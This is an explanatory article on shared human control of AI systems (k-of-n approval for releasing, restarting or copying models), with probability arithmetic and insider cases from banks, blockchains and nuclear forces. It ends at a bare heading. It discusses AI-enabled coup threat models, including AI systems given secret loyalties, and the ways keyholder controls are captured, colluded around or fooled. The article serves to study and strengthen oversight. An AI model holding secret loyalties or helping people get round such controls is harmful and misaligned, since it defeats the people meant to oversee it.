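# Capture, coercion and collusion of human keyholders in shared control of AI systems

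## What is a multi-party AI control scheme, and why share the keys?

A multi-party AI control scheme requires several people or bodies to agree before anyone can do certain things to an AI system, such as release it, modify it, restart it after a halt or obtain a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Banks have long protected vaults this way, and armed forces have done the same with nuclear weapons. AI companies now use the idea to control access to their most capable models, and researchers have proposed stricter versions for governments and for autonomous software agents.

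A multi-party control scheme has four parts. The controlled act is the act that nobody may carry out alone. The keyholders are the people or bodies whose approval counts towards authorising it, whether by cryptographic key, physical key or vote. The threshold is the number of approvals required. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n keyholders can authorise the act, and a set of keyholders large enough to meet the threshold is a quorum. The mechanism is whatever makes the rule binding, such as a lock, a program that checks signatures, a contract or a company's charter. Security officers call a requirement that two people act together dual control, the two-person rule or the four-eyes principle.

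The choice of which acts need shared approval deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, possibly for as long as they are in service, and above all for AI research. A rule that requires three signatures for a public release does not cover that use. The report proposes that a board and a technical team supervise internal use as well.

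### Locks and vetoes

Shared control can be enforced technically or legally. Technical enforcement uses a machine that blocks an action until it has k approvals. Under legal enforcement, a board, committee or officer has the right to say no, but this works only as long as the people running the system respect that right or a court makes them.

Two proposals illustrate technical enforcement. *Governable AI* (2025) requires human signatures on the rules that an AI system must obey. A signer plugs a hardware key into a terminal, and a chip in the key signs a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the rules. The module that enforces the rules checks the signature before loading them, so it can detect tampering along the way. In the multi-party version, any M of N authorised people must sign before new rules take effect; the suggested example is a parliamentary majority. *Toward a Global Regime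 for Compute Governance* (2025) controls the release of models. The chips that train a model encrypt its weights during training. Researchers can still train and test the model, but the weights are unusable outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants a key. This is in effect a two-of-two scheme, since release needs both the developer's decision and the oversight body's key. It does not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, so the proposal pairs it with limits on computing power.

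AI companies use rules rather than a lock of this kind to decide on releases. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, the chief executive and an employee designated the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to periodic risk reports and to the development and deployment plans that depend on them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of ordinary shareholders, must also approve. The two-of-two scheme then becomes one that needs four approvals. Anthropic describes no technical barrier that enforces any of these approvals. An executive who went ahead without the board would break the policy, and the consequences would come afterwards.

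Arrangements like these can seem to have more keyholders than they do. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Only the leadership's approval authorises a deployment, so the advisory group, however influential, holds no key in the sense defined above.

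Legal enforcement still has value because a board, unlike a program that counts signatures, can listen to reasons, ask for more evidence and change its mind about a case nobody foresaw. Technical enforcement still requires trust in the people who write the checking program, keep the list of valid keys and own the machine.

### Why share the keys?

The everyday reason to share the keys is that any one person may make a mistake, take a bribe or lose a password. If every sensitive request needs a second approval, a thief who steals one employee's credentials still cannot get in.

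A larger reason to share the keys is to prevent a small group from using AI to seize control of a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how this might happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could end that dependence. A leader could replace personnel with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Insiders at an AI project could give systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to the successors they design. A few executives or officials could also reserve for themselves systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

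Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But even a few battalions include many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI takes over their jobs, few people will be left who can refuse, among them those who must approve before anyone retrains the system, releases it or copies its weights. A coup that once needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials might then need only k signatures. The remaining approvals therefore matter more, but if k is only two or three, they are a weak substitute for the cooperation a coup used to need.

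The argument assumes AI systems that outperform top experts in the fields that matter for taking power. The risk from loyal or secretly loyal systems also assumes that armies and governments put such systems in key positions, which Forethought expects competition to push them to do. A harder objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to abolish the safeguards first. The report concedes that this could happen to many of its proposed measures, but replies that one person cannot remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would never attempt a coup without a clear opportunity. For shared keys, this reply works only if the leader cannot also change who holds the keys.

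Forethought therefore wants security that holds up against a company's own senior executives. Anthropic similarly recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, companies have controls or monitoring that restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. It offers this as advice for the whole industry but states that it cannot commit to following such advice unilaterally. Its own plan for that stage is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, meaning people who misuse their legitimate access.

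### What companies already do

Companies guard access to weights more concretely than any other act. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by an American research organisation that drew on interviews with 32 experts, explains why. Training GPT-4, then one of the leading models, reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who stole a comparable model's weights could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with no restrictions or monitoring. It helps defenders that the files for the largest models run to terabytes, so stealing them takes time and leaves traces, and that most work with a model does not require anyone to read the whole file. Requiring approval to read the whole file therefore gives a lot of protection with little disruption to ordinary work.

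RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and set out five security levels, each a benchmark of protective measures. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses this scale, recommending security roughly in line with level 4 for the stage at which AI can automate research.

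Anthropic added dual control over weights to its published safeguards in May 2025, when it listed two-party authorisation among more than 100 security controls for its new "AI Safety Level 3" (Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's). The rule requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources, according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It was still listed that August, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) similarly names "multi-party approval" among the access controls on unreleased weights, alongside encryption and logging. Neither company states in these documents who may serve as the second approver, who picks that person or whether the requester and approver may work for the same manager. Anthropic withholds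 some details of its rule on public safety grounds.

Anthropic says its protections for model weights do not cover state programmes that target the company, including by compromising an insider, or sophisticated insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders broadly, to include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights and anyone who can request temporary access to them. An employee who can file the request that needs a colleague's approval is therefore already a sophisticated insider. The approval rule defends against an intruder with one stolen account, or an employee without that kind of access. Anthropic does not offer it as a defence against two authorised colleagues who collude, and rud.is reports that sophisticated insiders remained out of scope in August.

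### Restarting a halted agent

The companies reveal little about how their approval rules work. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the full design of an approval rule for a different act, restarting an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) after a safety halt.

1. A monitor measures drift, meaning how far the agent's behaviour has moved from a baseline fixed at the start. If drift crosses a limit and then falls back within a set time, a recovery routine can restart the agent with no human involved.
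2. If drift stays above the limit for the whole period, the halt is persistent. The software may not clear it, because the design forbids the software to alter its own baseline.
3. The system compiles an evidence record: a hash of the baseline, the drift score, the time, a unique event number, a hash of the agent's activity log and the cause of the halt.
4. A human keyholder chooses to resume, to deny or to recalibrate (that is, to change the baseline), adds a reason and a scope, and signs the evidence and the decision together with a private key.
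5. A verifier accepts the result only if the signature is valid, the signer is on the register, nobody had revoked the signer's authority by then, the record is recent and its event number is new.

In the k-of-n version, k different keyholders must each sign the same evidence and decision, and the verifier counts each keyholder once. Fernandez proves that an attacker who controls fewer than k keys cannot produce a valid approval, except with negligible probability. The proof relies on the established difficulty of forging signatures in ed25519, the standard signature method the design uses.

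Fernandez then tested the code with three registered keyholders, Alice, Bob and Carol, and a threshold of two. In 1,000 attempts the attacker held Alice's key and forged Bob's signature with a random key. In another 1,000 the attacker submitted Alice's signature twice. The verifier rejected all 2,000. This is useful evidence about the software but not about people. If the code is correct, the forgery fails for mathematical reasons, so repeating it 1,000 times adds almost nothing to the first attempt. The test rules out a programming error in the checking or the counting. Such errors can have serious consequences. With the check on event numbers switched off, the verifier accepted one genuine approval 1,000 times instead of once.

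Another experiment in the same paper reveals more about shared control, though Fernandez designed it to test whether every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed decision. All 3,812 simulated halts did, 2,012 in recovery and 1,800 in a signature. A programmed policy, not a human, made each decision in the name of a single keyholder, Alice, and under the default settings it chose "resume" all 1,800 times. Stricter settings produced 1,037 resumptions, 727 denials and 36 recalibrations, and again every halt ended in recovery or a signature. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a keyholder who approves everything from one who thinks about each decision.

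Fernandez lists five kinds of attacker in the threat model, and the design defends against four: the outsider, the compromised program, the attacker who replays an old approval and the one who alters an approval in transit. The fifth, someone who has obtained a keyholder's private key, is out of scope. A keyholder who willingly signs a malicious decision also gets a valid approval, and the scheme then provides proof of who signed. Fernandez therefore describes the scheme as providing accountability and not access control. Fernandez suggests multiple signatures, key replacement and independent review as remedies, but these lie outside the basic protocol. Requiring k signatures raises the number of keys an attacker needs from one to k, but it cannot show that k people decided independently.

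The design also leaves an opening for whoever runs the machine. Any change to the register of keyholders needs a signed approval, but the operator decides how many signatures it requires. If the operator leaves that number at one, a single keyholder could enrol enough new keys to meet any threshold. Fernandez proves that an attacker with full access to the running software cannot forge an approval. Whether the attacker could restart the agent without an approval depends on who controls the computer, which signatures do not determine.

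### Nominal control

Alice's 1,800 approvals are a harmless laboratory example of nominal control, in which authority is shared on paper but one party makes the decisions. Such a scheme has named keyholders and a respectable threshold, and its records may all be in order. An auditor who inspected only the signatures would find nothing wrong.

Real schemes can reach that condition in five ways. The appointing authority, meaning whoever selects, renews or removes keyholders, can fill the posts with its own people or dismiss those who refuse. This is the plainest form of capture, the control of a keyholder's decisions through appointment, removal or dependence. Someone can bribe keyholders one at a time until the bribed ones make up a quorum. The keyholders can collude, agreeing among themselves to use or bypass the scheme against its purpose. Someone can coerce them into approving or refusing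 an act, by threat or legal compulsion. And someone can deceive them, so that they honestly approve an act that differs from the one they think they are approving.

Technical enforcement does prevent the simpler course of ignoring the keyholders and going ahead, but it offers much less protection against the five routes. A verifier like the one Fernandez built would accept approval from a hand-picked, bribed, colluding, frightened or misled quorum, because in each case the keys are on the register and the signatures are genuine.

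## How many keyholders must fail before the scheme fails?

A k-of-n scheme can fail in two ways. An attacker may gain a quorum by controlling k keyholders or their keys. There may also be a lockout, in which so many keyholders have lost their keys, fallen ill or refused to take part that even a proper request cannot go through. Raising the threshold k makes an attacker's quorum less likely and a lockout more likely.

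### The arithmetic

Suppose that each keyholder has the same probability p of falling under an attacker's control over some period, say a year, and that one keyholder's fall has no bearing on the others. The probability that exactly i of the n fall is C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The attacker needs at least k of them, so the terms from k upwards add up to the answer:

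P(compromised quorum) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Lockout has the same formula with a different starting point. If each keyholder has a probability q of losing the key or being out of reach, the rest cannot meet the threshold once n − k + 1 are missing:

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to i = n

Suppose there are three keyholders and p and q are both 0.05, a value assumed for illustration. Under 3-of-3, an attacker needs all three keyholders, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. But one missing key causes a lockout, which has probability 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or one in seven. Under 2-of-3, an attacker needs at least two keyholders, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. A lockout also takes at least two missing keys, so it has the same probability.

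Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 therefore lowers the chance of a compromised quorum by about 0.7 percentage points and raises the chance of a lockout by about 13.5 points. On these figures, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a compromised quorum would do at least 19 times as much harm as a lockout. Many acts do not meet that condition, but releasing a dangerous AI model could easily meet it, because a locked-out developer can wait or train again, whereas nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied.

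### A lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography, could not decrypt the result of its own election in November 2025. It votes with Helios, open-source software that adds up ballots while they are still encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts. Voting for seven posts closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

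The association had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual votes. The German technology news site heise online remarked in *WTF* that the association's members had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees.

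A reader commenting on security writer Bruce Schneier's post about the affair (Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*) pointed out that the new rule gives up the protection the old one was meant to provide. Another reader, Clive Robinson, proposed 3-of-5 instead. At the illustrative 5%, that rule reduces the probability of each failure to 0.00116, about a sixth of its level under 2-of-3. It tolerates two lost keys and still stops two colluding trustees, but it requires two more people who are as careful and honest as the first three.

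*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, reports that the IACR has used Helios every year since 2010. If all sixteen elections used the same 3-of-3 arrangement and no other key was lost, the one lockout suggests a loss rate of around 2% per trustee per election, rather than 5%. A single event is weak evidence for that estimate and no evidence about collusion. Anyone could see the lockout because the public election page showed which trustee had not supplied a share. Under the new rule, two trustees could secretly pool their shares and read votes without leaving any such sign, so past lockouts are much easier to count than past collusion.

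### Failing together

The formulas hold only if keyholders fail independently. Real keyholders often share an employer, an office, a brand of hardware or a login system, so a single event can compromise several of them at once (a common-cause failure).

If the earlier case also includes a 2% chance that some event gives the attacker all three keys at once, and the keyholders fail independently the other 98% of the time, the probability of a compromised quorum is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125, or about 2.0%, under 3-of-3. Under 2-of-3 it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%. The higher threshold now removes only about a quarter of the risk, whereas it made a compromised quorum 58 times less likely in the earlier case. The benefit shrinks because an event that hands over all three keys compromises the quorum at any threshold.

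| Rule | Compromised quorum, independent failures | Compromised quorum, with a 2% common cause | Lockout, independent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 0.003% |
| 8-of-9 | below 0.0001% | 2.0% | 7.1% |

The choice of rule changes the risk of a compromised quorum by several orders of magnitude when keyholders are independent. But when they share a weakness, the risk is between 2.0% and 2.7% under all five rules, and halving the probability of the common cause would reduce it more than adding any number of signatures.

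Keyholders can also fail from a common cause without an attack. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives the example of a clinic where a second physicist checks every plan. If the clinic is too busy, all the physicists work under the same time pressure and may all miss the same item. The review adds that such weaknesses last because, when a backup barrier prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the first barrier had failed. The barriers then decay until one day none of them holds.

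### Nine validators, one company

The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 followed that pattern. The bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. The bridge had nine validators, computers that each held a signing key, and any five could authorise a withdrawal. On 23 March an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions.

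Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) traces the fifth signature to November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran one validator, let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone who got into Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain five signatures. The attacker did so after compromising a single employee, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's own post-mortem.

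The probability model shows roughly how much protection the scheme had lost. If nine validators each had an independent 5% chance of compromise, an attacker would get five signatures about once in 30,000 trials. If one company runs four of them and its systems count as a single 5% risk, the attacker needs the company plus any one of the other five validators, which happens about once in 88 trials. With the forgotten permission in place, the company alone is enough, and the probability is one in 20. The rule remained five of nine throughout, so reading it alone would not have revealed the loss.

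Adding validators helps when somebody else runs them, so Sky Mavis's first diagnosis, that "the root cause of our attack was the small validator set", was only half right. A company that ran eleven of twenty-one validators would be just as exposed as one that could sign for five of nine.

The company also raised the threshold from five to eight, which would have left the same attacker three signatures short. It had originally chosen five because some validators were slow to keep up with the chain. If each validator is out of action 5% of the time, an 8-of-9 rule stalls withdrawals about 7% of the time, compared with 0.003% under 5-of-9. These stalls end when the validators catch up, whereas the IACR's key was lost permanently, so they may be acceptable for a bridge holding that much money.

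### Can more keyholders mean less security?

Sky Mavis planned to increase the number of validators from nine to more than 100. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the nuclear security scholar Scott Sagan, had warned against this kind of remedy. Sagan wrote it when experts were urging Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he argued that extra protection can backfire in three ways.

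The first is that "adding extra components can inadvertently create a catastrophic common-mode error". A second or third engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power, but each engine also adds a chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. Likewise, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. The argument applies to keyholders when the number of required approvals stays fixed. If two approvals suffice and the number of keyholders grows from three to nine, the chance that an attacker controls at least two rises from 0.7% to 7.1%, using the same illustrative 5% chance of controlling each keyholder.

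Another mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Suppose a reviewer working alone would let through 10% of bad requests. Two reviewers who stay equally careful and judge independently would let through 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they would let through 16%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. For instance, an AI company that trusted its approval rule might let many more employees request access to model weights.

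The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn agreed that guards are not independent components but objected that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead has each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards, compared with 84% with two in Sagan's version, and does not collapse as Sagan's does. If the reduction is 5%, adding guards brings the force to nearly 100%.

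Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, since a tiny one cannot spare two people for every critical task. One traitor also matters less in a larger force. If five guards face three attackers, a traitor among the guards may decide the fight, but among twenty guards he probably would not. For keyholders, this reply works only if the threshold grows with the group. A traitor among nine keyholders needs four accomplices under a 5-of-9 rule but only one under a 2-of-9 rule.

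The risk analyst George Apostolakis made a more sweeping objection in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), arguing that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security. Among other things, he questioned whether extra guards are redundant at all, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. This doubt applies less to shared keys, because a k-of-n rule treats all approvals as interchangeable. Sagan's reasoning may therefore suit keyholders better than the guards he wrote about.

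Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the three mechanisms in a guard force. Common-mode error alone was enough to make security rise and then fall as managers hired more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to one. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, and that infiltration becomes more likely as supervision falls behind. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that adding people backfires when vetting does not keep pace. Bunn had seen some evidence of vetting falling behind at American nuclear plants, where rushed hiring after 2001 appeared to weaken background checks.

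As a remedy, Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to record how well forces of different sizes perform. Organisations could similarly test keyholders by sending them requests they should reject and counting the approvals.

### A low threshold to stop, a high one to restart

A scheme can set a different threshold for each act. In the design by Fernandez, monitoring software can halt an AI agent without any keyholder's approval, but a persistent halt ends only when k keyholders sign. Suppose any one of three keyholders can stop a system, but all three must approve a restart. If each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable and a 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker, the chance that no keyholder can stop the system is one in 8,000, as is the chance that an attacker can restart it. The more likely failures are a needless stop and a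 blocked restart, each with a chance of about one in seven, and both leave the system switched off.

Letting any one keyholder stop the system but requiring all of them to restart it works well if a stopped system is harmless, as with an experimental agent in a laboratory. It works badly if a hospital or a power grid depends on the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats deadlock as a way of losing control, counting a group that cannot "come together" to choose its goals among those that have lost it. The rule also gives each keyholder a great deal of power, since one person could halt the system and refuse to restart it until the others paid or gave way. Letting one keyholder stop the system and any three of five restart it removes that veto, but the same person could stop the system again an hour later. The scheme therefore needs a way to suspend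 a keyholder, and whoever can do that has power over all the others.

A low threshold for stopping also does not help if nobody knows there is something to stop. Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals, and it halted the Ronin bridge only on 29 March, six days after the theft, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Keyholders also cannot stop the use of a model once someone has copied its weights to a computer they do not control, so only the threshold for granting access can prevent that harm.

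## How have trusted insiders defeated dual control in banks and secure facilities?

Most of what researchers know about insiders comes from those who were caught. Organisations often keep quiet about losing money or material to their own staff, and an insider who is never detected leaves no case to study. In the known cases, insiders usually used their own authorised access or a colleague's, and counted on the second person not looking closely.

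### What the case collections show

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents that 26 insiders carried out at American banks, credit unions and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. The team came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They drew their cases from Secret Service fraud files, news archives and court databases, then read the investigators' records and interviewed people involved, including two of the insiders.

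Most of the attacks took little skill. In 87% of the cases the insiders used simple, legitimate commands, and in 70% they exploited, or tried to exploit, weak points in software or procedures, such as authorised overrides. In about a quarter they used a colleague's account or an unattended terminal, or tricked someone who could grant access. Losses ranged from $168 to more than $691 million. In 85% of the incidents at least one other person knew something about the plan. That person was usually an accomplice or stood to gain, but in 22% of the incidents a co-worker knew.

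*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a later CERT study, covers 67 insider frauds dating from 2005 onwards. On average, the fraudster had worked for the organisation for more than five years before starting, and the victim took almost 32 months to notice. Managers did more damage than other staff ($200,105 against $112,188 on average) and continued for longer (33 months against 18). This is a problem for dual control because organisations usually pick managers as second approvers.

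How often insiders work together matters most to anyone designing such a rule. Only 13 of the 67 frauds involved any known collusion, and only four involved another insider. In a larger CERT collection of about 1,100 insiders, 128 (11.5%) colluded with another insider, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019). Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who had disagreed ten years earlier over how many guards are enough, cite a similar share, about 10%, from a database of crimes at guarded sites in their joint paper, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014).

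A second approver would not necessarily have stopped the nine in ten insiders who worked alone, since most of them did so because nothing required them to find a partner. Cummings and colleagues add that managers often drew unwitting subordinates into a fraud. The statistics count these cases as involving no collusion, but the managers would still have obtained two approvals.

The collections also leave out insiders who got away with it. Randazzo and colleagues say they cannot comment on unreported cases. CERT's collection has since grown to more than 3,000 incidents, but it holds only cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, according to the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). Two insiders who cover for each other may be harder to catch than one. If colluding insiders were half as likely to end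 up in court as lone ones, the 11.5% would correspond to a true share of about 21%. The bias could also run the other way, because each extra conspirator might confess.

Nuclear security experts seem to have been somewhat optimistic about the risk of insiders colluding. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most rated a single insider a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to a group of insiders. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

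### Barings: one man in both offices

Banks separate the front office, which makes trades, from the back office, which records them, confirms them with the other party and settles the payments. If a trader invents a deal, the back office should discover this when it tries to confirm it. At Barings, a London merchant bank, this separation did not exist in the Singapore futures business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Nick Leeson, the general manager of that business, both traded and ran the back office.

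In August 1994, Barings' own auditor warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" and a significant risk that the general manager could override controls (Los Angeles Times, 1995). He wanted Leeson to stop supervising the accounts immediately. But the audit also noted that the back office lacked experienced staff and that the Singapore business would lose profits if a competitor hired Leeson, which gave managers reasons to tolerate the arrangement. The Independent reported that a series of high-level meetings from October 1994 onwards led to no action.

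By the end of 1994 Leeson had lost more than £200 million, a loss that The Independent judged Barings could still have survived. On 11 January 1995 an official of the Singapore exchange wrote to complain that, because Leeson was away, nobody at Barings could explain a $100 million shortfall in account 88888, where he hid his losses. In February, 13 days before Barings collapsed, the bank's management committee considered a separate gap of $75 million. According to The Independent, the committee heard that Barings had paid the money to a French bank by mistake, and the head of group risk control called the gap an "operational error".

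London had one more strong check on Leeson, because only head office could send the cash he needed to meet the exchange's demands. It sent $921 million between the beginning of January and 24 February, relying on figures that Leeson's office supplied. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, the total loss stood at £827 million on 27 February and reached £927 million once administrators had closed every position. In the House of Lords that July, Lord Eatwell said the official inquiry had identified both Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" among the causes of the collapse (Hansard, 1995).

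The collapse was front-page news around the world, yet a currency trader in the sample of Randazzo and colleagues started doing much the same thing in 1997. He had written much of the software that his bank used to record, confirm and audit trades. His supervisor also managed the auditors who were supposed to check him. When the auditors raised concerns, they were told to drop the matter because the trader might get frustrated and quit. He lost the bank more than $600 million before anyone caught him in early 2002.

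### Société Générale: a trader who had been a checker

Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, did separate trading from the middle office, where staff process and check trades, but Jérôme Kerviel weakened that control because he had worked in both. He spent about five years in the middle office before becoming a junior trader in 2005. He then made huge one-way bets on European share indices and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction to make his overall exposure look small.

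He knew which kinds of trade the control staff would not need to confirm for some time, and he cancelled or replaced his fictitious trades before staff were due to check them. In its first public account, in January 2008, the bank also said that he had forged documents and used other employees' access codes to cancel some trades.

The bank's internal inquiry later counted more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading between mid-2006 and January 2008, including questions from Eurex, the exchange where he placed many of his trades. Control staff had mostly followed their procedures. They noticed an anomaly, asked him about it, received a technical-sounding answer and closed the query, but nobody was responsible for reviewing the queries together. When the bank discovered his positions, they totaled about €50 billion, more than its market value. Selling them left it with a loss of €4.9 billion.

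Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and did nothing while he made money. French courts convicted him, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss. The dispute matters less for shared control than it did for Kerviel, because he was deciding alone in either case. If his superiors knew, the checkers had given up their role, and if they did not, he had learned how to satisfy them.

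Kerviel brought mainly knowledge from his old job, and no administrator can revoke knowledge. Other insiders have used theirs in the same way. Randazzo and colleagues interviewed one who had worked out that auditors were more active at the end of a month, more so at the end of a quarter and most of all at the end of a year, and who timed his thefts accordingly. Bunn and Sagan describe how Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

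### Punjab National Bank: the message outside the ledger

Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, announced in February 2018 that staff at one Mumbai branch had helped jewellery companies obtain about $1.8 billion in fraudulent credit. The estimate later rose to about $2 billion. The companies belonged to Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, who deny wrongdoing.

The fraud used letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay a loan that another bank makes to its customer. To issue one, the branch should have checked that the customer had an approved credit limit or had put up cash, and entered the promise in the bank's main ledger. It would then tell the lending bank through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. SWIFT messages were under dual control, so one employee, the maker, prepared each message and another, the checker, authorised it.

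The bank had not connected its SWIFT terminals to its ledger, so staff could send a message, and a foreign branch of another bank could pay on it, without leaving any entry for auditors to find. Indian investigators accuse a deputy manager and a clerk of acting together as maker and checker to send the messages. Press accounts of the investigation also describe shared passwords. India's central bank said afterwards that it had warned banks at least three times since August 2016 about possible misuse of SWIFT.

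The deputy manager retired in 2017 after about seven years in the same post. In January 2018 the companies asked for new letters, and his successors demanded full cash security. The companies protested that they had never needed it before, so the staff looked for the earlier letters and found no trace of them in the ledger. His retirement had happened to put someone else in his job, which is what mandatory leave is meant to do.

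### Two officers, two keys

The US Air Force applies a much stricter version of dual control to its intercontinental missiles. Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and both must turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to operate alone. They also need codes that they receive only with a launch order, and normally a matching command from a second launch centre. No one has ever launched an American missile without authority, although the rules have not always been followed.

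On 29 August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. Several people should have inspected the missiles, but each skipped the inspection or did it incompletely. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody knew that the warheads needed a nuclear guard. Official inquiries later found that the Air Force's nuclear discipline had been eroding for years.

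Six years later the Associated Press reported that commanders had disciplined launch crews at Minot and at Malmstrom in Montana for leaving a blast door open while one of the two officers slept. The rules allow one officer to sleep during the long shift, but only with the door closed, so that nobody can reach the launch equipment while only one of them is awake. Other crews had reportedly done the same without getting caught. An intruder would still have had to get past the guards above ground and would not have had the codes, so the lapses did not come close to causing a launch, but each left a single alert officer in control of the equipment with the door open.

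In January 2014, investigators looking into drug possession found that officers at Malmstrom had been texting each other the answers to monthly tests on launch procedures. The Air Force implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, and removed nine commanders. The officers said they cheated because commanders expected perfect scores, and they were not plotting anything. Even so, dozens of people screened for nuclear duty kept a shared secret from the Air Force, while a two-person rule can fail if only two people collude.

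Bunn and Sagan describe a similar fraud by the guards at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium. The site tested the guards with mock attacks, and their employer, a contractor, earned bonuses for good results. Its managers told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target, and several participants said that the defenders had disabled the sensors that registered hits on them. The contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses for scores of "outstanding". Bunn's idea of measuring guard forces by mock attack works only if testers keep the test secret from the people who take it and from anyone whose pay depends on the result, and the same is true of any similar test of keyholders.

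### Where the second person goes missing

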